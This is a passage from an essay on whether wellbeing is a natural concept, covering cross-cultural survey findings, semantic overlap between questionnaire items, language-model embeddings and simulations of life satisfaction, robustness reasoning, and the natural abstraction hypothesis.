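Some people are also wary of happiness. Krys and colleagues describe beliefs that it attracts misfortune, makes someone a worse person or harms others. People who hold these beliefs already have some idea of what happiness is, because the beliefs are about what it leads to. For example, someone who avoids celebrating a promotion for fear of bad luck has to recognize happiness in order to avoid it.

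In *Family Well-Being Is Valued More Than Personal Well-Being* (2021), Krys and others asked people in Canada, Colombia, Japan and Poland how much they valued different kinds of wellbeing. People generally valued their family's wellbeing above their own, in both more and less individualist countries. Canadians, Colombians and Poles most valued the family's life satisfaction, while Japanese people most valued its interdependent happiness.

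A mother who would give up her own satisfaction for her children's may care more about her children than about her own wellbeing. Or she may think that she can't be doing well while they are doing badly. In that case, a scale that covers only her own life leaves out part of what she means by wellbeing. Ratings of importance are consistent with both explanations, as they were for Lena's neighbours.

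Asking people to judge particular cases is a better way to find out what they take happiness to be. Fan Yang, Joshua Knobe and Yarrow Dunham did this in *Happiness Is from the Soul* (2021), with descriptions of people who all felt good but differed in moral character. American children as young as four judged the bad characters less happy than the good ones. Chinese speakers showed a similar pattern with two words for happiness. In both languages, people's judgements of happiness depended partly on moral goodness, which scales of life satisfaction and affect balance do not measure.

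## What language models recover from questions about wellbeing

People who agree that they are satisfied with their lives usually also agree that their lives are close to their ideal. This could be a fact about people, or the two statements could just mean nearly the same thing. If wellbeing questionnaires agree mainly because their questions overlap in meaning, their agreement is better evidence about language than about people's lives. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, can help check this by measuring how similar two questions are before anybody answers them. What the models learn about wellbeing is also evidence about whether other observers would share the concept.

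### Questions that overlap in meaning

According to the semantic theory of survey response, answers to two questions may correlate simply because the questions mean similar things. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who agrees that today is Monday and so also agrees that tomorrow is Tuesday. Nobody would explain this by an underlying trait. But someone who says she likes her workplace will probably also say she doesn't want to quit, and a researcher may report this as a discovery that job satisfaction keeps people from leaving.

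Arnulf and colleagues measured the similarity of every pair of questions in several surveys, using two methods much older than today's language models. One, latent semantic analysis, treats words as similar if they appear in similar texts, such as newspaper articles. It gives "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity of 0.80, although they have no words in common. "The radius of spheres" and "the music of spheres" share most of their words but score only 0.01. The other method uses a database of word meanings that linguists compiled.

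The researchers then checked how well these similarities predicted which questions would correlate in the answers of people in Norway:

| Respondents | Subject | Variation in correlations explained by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,649 people at a financial company | Leadership | 79% |
| 255 people at a government research agency | Leadership, motivation and work | 53% |
| 981 people in the armed forces | Leadership, motivation and work | 47% |
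| 5,332 business students | Personality | 0.4% |

These percentages describe pairs of questions, not people. The leadership survey's 45 questions make 990 pairs. Similarity of meaning largely predicted which pairs had high correlations and which had low or negative ones, but it could not predict whether a particular employee admired her boss.

The 79% also depended on human help. Both methods rate opposites such as "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, so the researchers decided in advance, on theoretical grounds, that statements about absent or passive bosses would correlate negatively with the other statements. They were nearly always right, but this means that the researchers, not the software, separated the good bosses from the bad ones. That separation probably accounts for much of the 79%.

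Arnulf and colleagues expected the method to fail on the personality questionnaire, because such questionnaires are designed to cover many kinds of behaviour. Wellbeing scales vary in breadth. The five statements of the Satisfaction With Life Scale are close to paraphrases of one another, while the Global Flourishing Study's twelve questions range from physical health to worrying about bills. Overlap in meaning is therefore a much better explanation for a single factor in the life satisfaction scale than in the flourishing questions.

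Answers can be informative even when the questions overlap in meaning. Someone who agrees that today is Monday and that tomorrow is Tuesday has told us what day it is, though her second answer adds nothing. Likewise, the theory is compatible with people reporting their satisfaction accurately. It mainly weakens the inference that if two questionnaires agree, the theories of wellbeing behind them do too, because two theorists may have written similar questions.

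Similarity in meaning between survey questions also matters for comparisons between countries. Arnulf and colleagues calculated this similarity from English texts, yet it predicted answers that people gave in Norwegian. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* asks whether surveys can detect cultural differences at all if their results follow from the meaning of the questions. The same doubt applies to Swami and colleagues' finding that the Satisfaction With Life Scale forms one factor in 65 countries. Any faithful translation keeps the scale's five statements close in meaning, so they might form a single factor even where people judge their lives very differently.

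The meaning of the questions can't fully explain how strongly the answers correlate, however. Answers to the Global Flourishing Study's questions correlated with each other about three times as strongly in Hong Kong as in Egypt. The correlations would be about equally strong in both places if meaning alone determined them and the translations preserved it. The gap must come from differences in people's lives, in how they answer surveys or in how they understand the questions.

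### Finding factors without respondents

Newer language models measure the meaning of whole sentences, so researchers can use them to run a factor analysis on a questionnaire nobody has filled in. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) describes software that does this in a few steps.

1. A model converts each statement into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The model that Yanitski and Westbury use produces 4,096 numbers per statement. They work like coordinates on a map, and training places sentences with similar meanings close together.
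2. The software calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists (the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers).
3. The similarities go into a table, just as correlations would.
4. The software runs an ordinary factor analysis on the table.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "I am satisfied with my life" at (4, 3) and "My life is close to my ideal" at (3, 4). Multiplying the first numbers together and the second numbers together gives 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Each embedding has a length of √(16 + 9) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

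Another example has four statements, two about satisfaction and two about friendship. The similarity is 0.8 between statements on the same subject and 0.3 between those on different subjects. The eigenvalues are 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. All four statements load equally on the first factor, which covers 60% of the total. The second covers 30% and separates satisfaction from friendship. This looks just like the result of a wellbeing survey, with a general factor and two narrower subjects, but it contains no information about anybody's life.

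The general factor is the least trustworthy part of such a result. Yanitski and Westbury note that all embeddings resemble one another to some extent, so even unrelated statements have similarities well above zero. A table of positive similarities nearly always produces a general factor, whatever the questionnaire is about.

Opposites are also still a problem for embeddings. In a personality questionnaire that Yanitski and Westbury analysed, the average similarity was 0.58 between opposite statements about the same trait and 0.57 between statements about different traits. This makes it harder to measure feelings, because "I feel happy" and "I feel sad" are both short statements about mood and will have similar embeddings, but people who agree with one tend to reject the other.

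Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, deal with this by subtracting the questionnaire's average embedding from each statement's embedding. Suppose "I feel happy" is at (6, 2) and "I feel sad" is at (6, −2). Their similarity is 32 / 40, or 0.80. If the average is (6, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the similarity becomes −1. They applied this method to 57 statements about what people value, such as independence or security, and it explained 55% of the variation in how similar the values are in people's answers.

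But subtracting the average makes a general factor harder to find. The adjusted embeddings must cancel out across the questionnaire, so negative similarities must balance the positive ones. In a questionnaire with only positive statements, this makes it practically impossible for every statement to load strongly on one factor in the same direction. Researchers will therefore almost always find a general factor in such a questionnaire if they keep the average and almost never if they subtract it, so embeddings alone are a poor way to decide whether wellbeing has one.

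### How well wording predicts people's answers

Yanitski and Westbury review studies that have since compared embeddings with real answers on several subjects close to wellbeing. Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained a language model to predict how strongly pairs of survey questions correlate and tested it on new questions. Its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the real correlations between single questions and at 0.84 with those between whole scales. Scales are easier to predict because averaging several questions reduces the effect of each one's quirks. To predict the correlations between scales, the researchers also had to specify which questions were worded in the opposite direction.

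Feraco and Toffalini (2025) compared how similar the questions in a character strengths questionnaire were in wording with how strongly 31,697 people's answers to them correlated. The two measures correlated at 0.67, so similarity in wording explained about 45% of the variation in the correlations between answers. Every factor model that fitted the wording also fitted the answers, but about half of the models that did not fit the wording fitted the answers too, so a researcher who relied on wording alone would have rejected some good models of how people answer.

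Yanitski and Westbury's own comparison used a personality questionnaire answered by 874,434 people. Similarity in meaning between items correlated at 0.46 with similarity in people's answers to them. That is much stronger than the near-zero result Arnulf and colleagues found for personality, although the two teams used different questionnaires and different software.

Kojima and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the closest match between wording and answers, using 145 Japanese statements about psychiatric symptoms. Analyses of the statements' wording and of people's answers each produced a general factor. The two factors had a congruence of 0.97, where 1 means the same pattern of loadings.

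General factors almost automatically score high on congruence, even when their loadings differ. Suppose three statements load at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on one factor, and at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on another. The usual formula multiplies the matching loadings and adds the products, which gives 1.06, then divides by 1.10, the total if the two sets were the same. The congruence is 0.96, although the order of the statements is reversed. Kojima and colleagues' loadings may have matched much better than these, but a congruence of 0.97 can't establish that.

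Their narrower factors are more informative because they didn't match. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers, but not in the analysis of how similar the questions were in meaning. Yanitski and Westbury suggest that the two occur together, perhaps for bodily reasons, even though people describe them differently.

In *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used software to group questionnaire statements by their text alone. The Chinese version of the EPOCH wellbeing scale for adolescents has four statements each on engagement, perseverance, optimism, connectedness and happiness. The software grouped all 20 as the scale's designers intended. It did slightly worse with questionnaires on distress and personality, where it placed 93% and 96% of the statements, respectively, in groups dominated by statements on the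 same subject.

This test was easy in some ways because all 20 statements are positive, so opposites could not cause errors in the software's grouping. The researchers also recommend that, when the number of topics in a scale is known, the number of groups be set to that number or one more.

The result shows that the designers wrote clearly about five different subjects. Software that sorts statements into separate groups can't detect whether those subjects go together in people's lives, but people's answers can show this. Among 17,854 people in China, scores on the five subjects correlated at about 0.55 to 0.73. Adolescents who felt more connected to others also tended to be happier and more optimistic.

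Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, directly rate the similarity of pairs of questions from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Grouping the questions by these ratings put 66% of them in the right category across 43 questionnaires, compared with 32% by chance. The ratings also predicted how eight scales, including scales of pleasant and unpleasant feeling, correlate in people's answers. But the predictions correlated with the real figures at 0.41 when the researchers averaged the ratings for each pair of scales, and at 0.73 when they took the median. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only 28 pairs of scales.

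None of these studies compares the wording of rival wellbeing scales, such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale and Ryff's, with how people answer them. That comparison would help most here because it could show how much of the near-perfect correlation between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing comes from overlap in meaning. Goodman and colleagues removed only the most obvious overlap when they dropped the questions about good feelings.

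### Predicting the satisfaction of 64,000 people

Language models can also predict how satisfied a person is from a description of their circumstances, which requires more than recognizing that two sentences are alike. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested this with answers from the World Values Survey. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries and described each person by 46 characteristics. A description might be of a woman aged 25 to 34 in Brazil who finished secondary school, works full-time, is in good health and rates her freedom at 7 out of 10. The model then predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

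The researchers compared GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B with ordinary regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each characteristic adds to or subtracts from satisfaction. The regression's predictions were wrong by 1.37 points on average. The language models' average errors ranged from 1.57 points for GPT and Llama to 1.80 for Gemma.

The regression had a large advantage, because the researchers fitted it to the satisfaction scores of four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, while the language models received no satisfaction scores. Coming within 0.2 points of the regression is therefore better than it first seems. An error of 1.57 is still hard to judge, because the main comparison leaves out the simplest method, predicting the average score for everybody.

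The models correctly predicted whether most characteristics go with higher or lower satisfaction, but often got the strength of the link wrong. They underestimated how much income and a sense of freedom matter, and exaggerated the harm from unemployment and poor health. They also gave too much weight to education, which has little connection with satisfaction once income, health and similar factors are held constant. Satisfaction rises more with income in less developed countries than in developed ones, but the models predicted almost the same increase in both.

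The models predicted little of the difference between countries. After adjusting for people's characteristics, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models predicted that nearly all countries would be within half a point of the United States, and Llama predicted that they would be within 0.2 points. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models did not predict this.

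Not all of this necessarily counts against the models. Some of the differences between countries may come from how people use the scale, and a model that ignored those differences could describe people's lives accurately even if it predicted their answers wrongly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that the differences are genuine because they recur across surveys, but a national habit of giving high scores would also recur.

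The models' errors were larger in poorer countries with less internet access. The researchers attribute this to a lack of text from those countries. That is plausible, particularly since the models seemed to apply the same relationship between income and satisfaction to every country. Answers in some poorer countries may also contain more random error, as the Global Flourishing Study found in Nigeria, which makes scores harder to predict by any method.

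Telling a model about a region can reduce its errors there, but it can also change its predictions for other regions. When researchers told Claude that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction, its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe moved closer to the real scores. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, though the researchers had told it nothing about that region.

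All four models were fairly small, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to what current models can do. The pattern of the errors may persist in newer models if it comes from the text rather than from the models' limitations, but only tests of newer models can show whether it does.

A language model can get the direction of a relationship wrong, which is a more serious mistake than getting its strength wrong. *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures* (2025) compared human data on personality and wellbeing in different regions with answers that a language model produced. Outgoing people were happier than others in the human data but less happy in the model's answers.

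### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models rely on associations between words rather than an understanding of wellbeing. To test this, they invented characteristics that nobody could have written about. They then generated fake research papers reporting, for instance, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with their lives and that those with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied.

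After giving a model these fake papers, the researchers asked it to predict the satisfaction of people with either characteristic, or with one of five others that fell between the two in meaning and that the papers did not mention. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, lists all five, including hearing whispers from fairies, befriending creatures that talk in riddles and keeping a dragon as a pet.

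GPT, Gemma and Llama also changed their predictions for the five characteristics in between, which the papers did not cover. The satisfaction they predicted declined gradually from the unicorn end of the scale to the dinosaur end. When the researchers swapped the findings in the papers, the slope reversed. Papers about unrelated inventions produced no slope. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction as the other models', but so little that the change could have been chance.

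The researchers used four such pairs of inventions, and the results were similar enough to show that these models extend what they read to things with similar meanings. The researchers go too far in concluding that the models depend on similarity between words instead of conceptual understanding, because they had no human group for comparison. A person who trusted the papers would probably also think hearing fairies is more like hearing unicorns than like owning a dinosaur, and base their predictions on that. A learner that never extended a finding beyond the exact case it had read about would also be of little use.

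The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that similarity of meaning can influence predictions even where there are no facts about wellbeing for it to reflect. This makes it more plausible that the models overrated education because people so often write about it as part of a successful life.

### Learning the structure or inheriting a description

These results seem to support the view that other learners would form our concept of wellbeing. No one fitted the models to satisfaction scores, but they still learned from text to connect satisfaction with health, work, income and freedom. Software that compares sentences can sort the questions on a wellbeing scale into the subjects psychologists intended. These systems are very different from humans, so the structure seems easy to learn, at least from this kind of data.

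But the people who wrote a language model's training text already had the concept of wellbeing. The model's answers are therefore much like a daughter's rating of her father's satisfaction when she only repeats what he has told her. The model may have learned a description of wellbeing without detecting anything in people's lives that the description refers to.

The two interpretations lead to different predictions where what people write about wellbeing differs from how they live. A model that has learned the structure of wellbeing should give answers that match people's lives, while one that has learned people's descriptions of it should give answers that match their writing. The answers exaggerate the importance of education and treat money as equally important in rich and poor countries, which fits the second prediction.

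The Latin American results fit neither prediction well. Researchers have written about the region's unusually high satisfaction for decades, but the models did not recover it. They apparently failed to use some of the descriptions available to them, which may be a weakness of small models.

Kojima and colleagues' finding about insomnia gives less support to inheritance than it seems to. Statements about sleeping badly and about physical pain mean different things, so it is not a mistake for a model to give them different embeddings. A language model asked whether people with insomnia often have physical symptoms might well answer correctly, since doctors write about this link. Low similarity between two statements doesn't show that a model hasn't learned that the conditions they describe often occur together.

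What a model learns also depends on whose writing it is trained on. In *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018) trained the older kind of software on three collections of text. Business journalism best explained answers about leadership, press releases those about results, and ordinary newspapers those about motivation. If the same is true of wellbeing, models may share our concept because they learn from similar writing, which would make it a convergent abstraction rather than a natural one.

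A language model's description of wellbeing can be true even if the model learned it from human writing. People write that illness and unemployment make life worse partly because they have lived through them. Someone who has never been to sea can correctly learn from sailors that storms are dangerous, but her agreement gives us no independent reason to believe them. A language model's agreement with human writers adds little for the same reason.

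Predicting satisfaction also doesn't show what the models would classify as wellbeing. A model could predict Brother Tomas's score of 9 from his faith, health and sense of freedom without assessing whether a man who worries all day is doing well.

The evidence would be more convincing if a model predicted a pattern in people's answers that nobody had described when it was trained. Researchers could write new questions, record the model's predictions of how the answers will correlate, and only then survey people. Hommel and Arslan came close to this by publishing their plan in advance and testing their model on new questions. But they had trained it on people's answers to other questions, so it had already learned from those answers which statements tend to go together.

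## Would other learners form the same concept?

The argument that other observers would also arrive at the concept of wellbeing has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher Wimsatt (1981) warns against long chains of reasoning for this reason and prefers conclusions that several independent methods support. If three independent methods each give a wrong answer 20% of the time, all three are wrong at once less than 1% of the time.

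Measures of wellbeing agree in that they share a large common component. We do not yet know whether a structure in people's lives explains that component, whether other learners would notice that structure, or whether they would draw its boundaries where people do.

### Why agreement needs independent errors

Wimsatt calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, and agreement between different psychological scales is one of his examples. Philosophers often illustrate the idea with the physicist Jean Perrin's estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. He used several unrelated methods and got similar answers. Such agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

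Agreement between methods can also mislead. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s came to believe that bacteria contained a new structure, the mesosome. Fitz-James preserved bacteria in several ways, saw mesosomes with both light and electron microscopes, and claimed to see them in living bacteria too. Biochemists purified them and tried to find out what they did. New ways of preserving bacteria later helped convince most scientists that mesosomes were an artefact.

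Wimsatt gives an example closer to wellbeing research. In group selection, evolution favours traits because they help a whole group. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models implied that this rarely matters. Their agreement looked impressive because some of the biologists who built them were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical. Then Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles and found that it had large effects. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker, and every model contained at least three of them.

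Hedonist and Aristotelian questionnaires could share errors in the same way when the same people fill in both. How much this matters depends on how closely the errors are related. Suppose *n* measures each equal the truth plus an error, the errors are all about the same size, and every pair of errors correlates at *ρ*. Averaging the measures then removes only as much error as averaging this number of independent ones:

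*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Ten measures whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as only about 1.8 independent measures, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8. A hundred would count as 1.98, and no number of them would count as more than 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) make the general point in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of related sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

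Nobody knows the correct *ρ* for questionnaires that the same person fills in. It is probably lower for ratings by different people. In the study of Toronto students and their parents, using all four raters instead of self-ratings alone raised the correlation with underlying wellbeing from 0.62 to 0.81. A rough calculation suggests that, if the raters were equally accurate, the four counted as about three independent ones, or fewer if the whole family shared some errors.

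An invented example shows how independence affects the second premise, that a structure in people's lives best explains the agreement. Suppose someone at first considers a real structure and an artefact, such as cheerful answering, equally likely explanations. Questionnaires would agree with probability 0.9 if the real structure is the explanation and 0.6 if the artefact is. Once she learns that they agree, the probability of a real structure is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

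Now suppose she finds the same agreement in ratings by relatives, which has a probability of 0.9 if the structure is real but only 0.2 if it is an artefact. This multiplies her odds of 1.5 to 1 by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, giving 6.75 to 1, a probability of about 87%. Another batch of questionnaires from the same people would have left her near 60%. People who answer cheerfully once will probably do so again, so the new questionnaires would agree whichever explanation is right.

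Stegenga and Menon point out that multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the two checks are independent whichever explanation is true. Using different instruments does not guarantee independence. They also show that two findings together can support a hypothesis less than either does alone.

For example, suppose that if the structure is real, each of two tests succeeds 60% of the time, but both succeed only 20% of the time because real lives are messy. If the agreement is an artefact, each test succeeds 40% of the time, and they always succeed together. Starting from even odds, learning that one test succeeded raises the probability of a real structure to 60%, but learning that both succeeded lowers it to 33%. The five indicators of wellbeing in Twitter posts, which agreed suspiciously well, may be an example of this.

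In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach offers a more practical account of diversity, in which a new method adds something if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. Relatives' ratings can rule out the possibility that measures agree because some people habitually answer cheerfully. The link between satisfaction and feeling passed this check in Toronto, but the researchers did not ask about purpose or growth. Wages and rents rule out more rival explanations, but only for state averages in the US. The second premise is therefore fairly secure for satisfaction and feeling, but much less so for flourishing.

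### Agreement about what?

Agreement between wellbeing scales could reveal a real pattern without showing that the pattern is wellbeing. Suppose that in some country height, income and good teeth go together because well-fed children grow tall, do well at school and see dentists. The measures would agree for a real reason, but it wouldn't follow that being tall is good for people.

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, raise a version of this objection. Psychologists usually validate a questionnaire by checking that the answers have a sensible structure and correlate with what they should. Alexandrova and Haybron accept this method in principle, and compare it to how physicists developed the concept of temperature and thermometers together, using each to correct the other. But they argue that in practice the test is too easy to pass, because almost everything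 in wellbeing research correlates with almost everything else, and nearly any result can be made to fit common sense, including both that money buys happiness and that it doesn't.

Life evaluation correlates more strongly with income than feelings do, while feelings correlate more strongly with respect and friendship. Both patterns are plausible, so statistics can't show which is the better measure of wellbeing, though some researchers prefer life evaluation because of its link with income. If hedonism is true, a weak link between feelings and income may mean that income matters less than people think.

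Researchers who use statistics to choose questions can also end up with the wrong ones. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule began as a long list of English mood words, which its designers shortened using factor analysis. They kept "alert" and "attentive" but dropped joy, sadness and serenity. Alexandrova and Haybron doubt that anyone who began by asking which feelings matter most in a person's life would have chosen this list.

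One reply is that researchers chose the scales in these comparisons to measure things they think are good for people. Hedonists chose pleasure, and Aristotelians chose growth and purpose. Alexandrova and Haybron themselves say that any theorist accepts that people's feelings and judgements about their lives are relevant to their wellbeing. Agreement between such measures is therefore better evidence about wellbeing than agreement between height and teeth.

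This reply works well for feelings and satisfaction, which nearly everyone thinks matter, but it can't show that everything else in the cluster matters. The scale that measures wealth, looks, sex and status also correlates with the others at 0.50 or more. A philosopher who thinks status is worthless has no reason to change her mind because of this correlation, since status could accompany wellbeing without being part of it.

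Alexandrova and Haybron suggest that researchers should also assess a scale's "normative validity", meaning how well it reflects what makes the thing it measures important. At the least, it should count against a scale if no theory of wellbeing treats what it measures as important. Some sceptics would want more. According to *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (2023), construct validation does not answer people who doubt that scientific methods are the right way to find out what wellbeing is. Stronger correlations would not persuade them, even if many independent methods produced them.

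### Natural abstractions

The third premise is that other learners could detect the structure and would gain by representing it. The most ambitious reason to believe this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. The introductory website AISafety.info explains it with a wheel. Describing every atom in a wheel would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but predicting how the wheel will affect a cart takes only a few, such as its size and how fast it turns. According to the hypothesis, most of the world can be summarised this way, a wide range of minds would settle on the same summaries because those summaries are efficient, and ordinary human concepts are close to them.

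The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let *X* be all the details of a system and *f*(*X*) a short summary of them. The summary is a good abstraction if, for anything *Y* that is far enough away from the system,

*P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))*

Someone who knows the summary predicts *Y* as well as someone who knows every detail. "Far away" can mean distant in space or separated by many steps of cause and effect.

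For wellbeing, let *X* be everything about Ana's life, and let *Y* be whether she comes to work on Monday, visits her mother or falls ill next winter. Wellbeing would be a natural abstraction if a few numbers about how her life is going contained nearly all the information that her sleep, moods and friendships give about such events. The evidence is mixed. A learner could save a lot of storage by keeping one number in the mostly British and American samples where a single factor covers about 72% of the variation. It would lose far more information by doing so with Egyptian data, where the figure is about 29%.

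Many predictions also call for something narrower than wellbeing. A learner predicting resignations, for example, should track satisfaction with work. An overall summary is more useful to someone who has to choose on a person's behalf. A doctor deciding whether to recommend a painful treatment has to weigh months of pain against the patient's extra years with family.

AISafety.info says that particular conceptions of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, are unlikely to be natural abstractions, but that some parts of human values, and the things they depend on, may be. On that view, many learners might have concepts of pain, illness and friendship without combining them into a concept of wellbeing. Defenders of the third premise can reply that wellbeing is a much broader concept than Athenian virtue, and that people in very different places seem to recognise a life that is going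 badly. But they are all human, so we can't infer from their agreement what a different kind of learner would do.

The general hypothesis is also hard to test. AISafety.info reports that the limited evidence from humans, some animals and AI systems fits the hypothesis, but that the hypothesis still has no good technical definition. A learner may also lack a concept only because it has never met the relevant cases. People who have never seen snow have no use for the concept, but they would quickly recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing if they moved somewhere cold. It is therefore better to test how few examples a learner needs to form a concept than whether it already has the concept.

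### Convergent abstractions

In May 2026, a critic of Wentworth's idea proposed a weaker alternative, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which is based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes although their ancestors looked very different, because both need to swim fast and water resists them in the same way. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look nothing like sharks, so the shark's shape depends on having a backbone as well as on the physics of water.

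The concept of wellbeing might likewise depend on learners having similar data, tasks and memory limits. Agreement among similar learners fits both hypotheses, so only learners that differ from us in important ways can help decide between them.

Which lives look alike to a learner also depends on what it compares. If it grouped the five people in the opening example by life satisfaction, it would put Brother Tomas with Eve, the best-off of the five, because both score 9. If it grouped them by affect balance, it would put him with Ana, the worst-off, who has the lowest score apart from his. Wentworth's research tries to avoid this problem by defining abstractions by the information they carry instead of how close things are on some chosen scale. This approach has not yet been shown to work for something like wellbeing.

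### Three learners unlike us

The people who have judged wellbeing so far all have bodies that get hungry, tired and ill, feel roughly the same emotions, and live among other people whose help they need. The researchers among them also belong to a single tradition, in which psychologists read one another's papers and borrow one another's questions.

That tradition may explain some of the apparent convergence. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper about building AI systems that help people flourish, cites the Global Flourishing Study for the claim that the ingredients of a good life can vary between cultures while still producing convergent constructs. But the study's designers chose its six topics before anyone answered, so finding the same six in many countries is not surprising.

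The table compares three other learners with human observers. One learns only from human writing, and another only from video, heart rates, movements and purchases, with no words. The third is an alien that watches people from a distance.

| | Body | Emotions | Social life | Research tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner from text | Only descriptions | Only descriptions | Only descriptions | Shared |
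| Learner from video and sensors | Observes human bodies | Observes faces and behaviour | Observes people together | Not shared |
| Alien | Perhaps a very different one | Unknown | Unknown | Not shared |

Researchers have studied only one of the three learners in any detail, the one that learns from text. But it is the least useful test, because it may only repeat what people have written about wellbeing.

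A system that learned from video and sensor data would be a much better test. It would probably find that moving slowly, sleeping badly, seeing few people and often visiting doctors tend to go together. That cluster overlaps with low wellbeing, but it is closer to illness or depression than to dissatisfaction with life. The system might also group Tomas with a destitute man, since both eat little and own almost nothing.

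However, people's behaviour is also evidence of how they judge their lives. Tomas is free to leave the monastery and could support himself elsewhere, yet he stays year after year. The destitute man takes any job or meal he can find. A learner that compared what people do when they have a choice could tell the two men apart without hearing either speak. Distinguishing Tomas from the orphan who stays because he cannot imagine any other life would be harder, since both turn down every alternative.

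Researchers could test such a learner by giving it a few labelled examples of people with ordinary lives who are doing well or badly, then asking it to classify monks, new parents, soldiers and people with chronic illnesses. If its judgements matched people's, the concept would look more natural. If it got the ordinary cases right and the unusual ones wrong, it would have learned something that only correlates with wellbeing. Even a match would leave some doubt, because people would have chosen what to film and measure.

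Imagining an alien learner helps to show which parts of the concept of wellbeing might depend on being human. An alien with a body would probably understand damage and repair, and might see that a starving person is doing badly in much the same way as a wilting plant. Learning that people seek some feelings and avoid others would also help it predict what they do.

Another learner might still lack the idea that wellbeing belongs to individuals. If its species lived like bees, it might ask how well the family or village is doing and treat a single person much as we treat a cell. Some people already think a little like this, since they value their family's wellbeing above their own. The case for a shared concept is therefore stronger for ingredients such as pain, health and fulfilled desires than for the idea that each person has their own wellbeing.

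### Correlated measures at the extremes

The fourth premise, that other learners would draw the same boundaries, is easiest to defend for clear cases. Someone who is ill, lonely, miserable and dissatisfied is doing badly according to every theory discussed here, and any learner that noticed these problems occur together would presumably agree. Most of the Americans in Goodman and colleagues' study fell into groups that ranked in the same order on every measure, so a learner could rank those groups without deciding which measure matters most.

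It would have difficulty with unusual people. The table shows the average scores that people with high hedonic wellbeing would have on other measures, based on the corrected correlations that Margolis and colleagues found (0.79, 0.62 and 0.50) and the assumption that the scores jointly follow a bell curve. All figures are in standard deviations above the average.

| Hedonic wellbeing | Life satisfaction | Eudaimonia | Rich and Sexy |
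|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

We estimate a person's eudaimonia score by multiplying their hedonic score by the correlation. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on feeling scores, on average, about 0.4 standard deviations lower on eudaimonia than on feeling. For someone three standard deviations above average, the gap is about 1.1. The people with the most pleasant lives are well above average on flourishing, but most of them are not among the people who flourish the most. About one in 24 of them would be below average on wealth, looks, sex and status.

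These figures are reliable only if a bell curve still describes the data at the extremes, where there is hardly any evidence. In a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above average, so we would expect only one or two such people among the 1,213 in the three samples. The correlations might be stronger or weaker among such people than among everyone else.

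The choice of measure would therefore matter a great deal to someone looking for the best possible lives. Two learners that searched for the single best life, one by hedonic standards and the other by eudaimonic standards, would find very different lives, even though they agreed about most of the people they had already assessed. The choice would matter less to a ministry that wants to help the worst-off half of the population, because it would choose many of the same people with any of these measures.

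### Breaking a correlation on purpose

Checking whether wellbeing measures agree about unusual people is a less demanding test than checking whether they agree after a deliberate change to people's lives. The measures correlate because of causes at work in ordinary lives, and a deliberate change can bypass those causes. Similarly, a wall thermometer is a good guide to a room's temperature, but holding a match under it raises the reading without warming the room.

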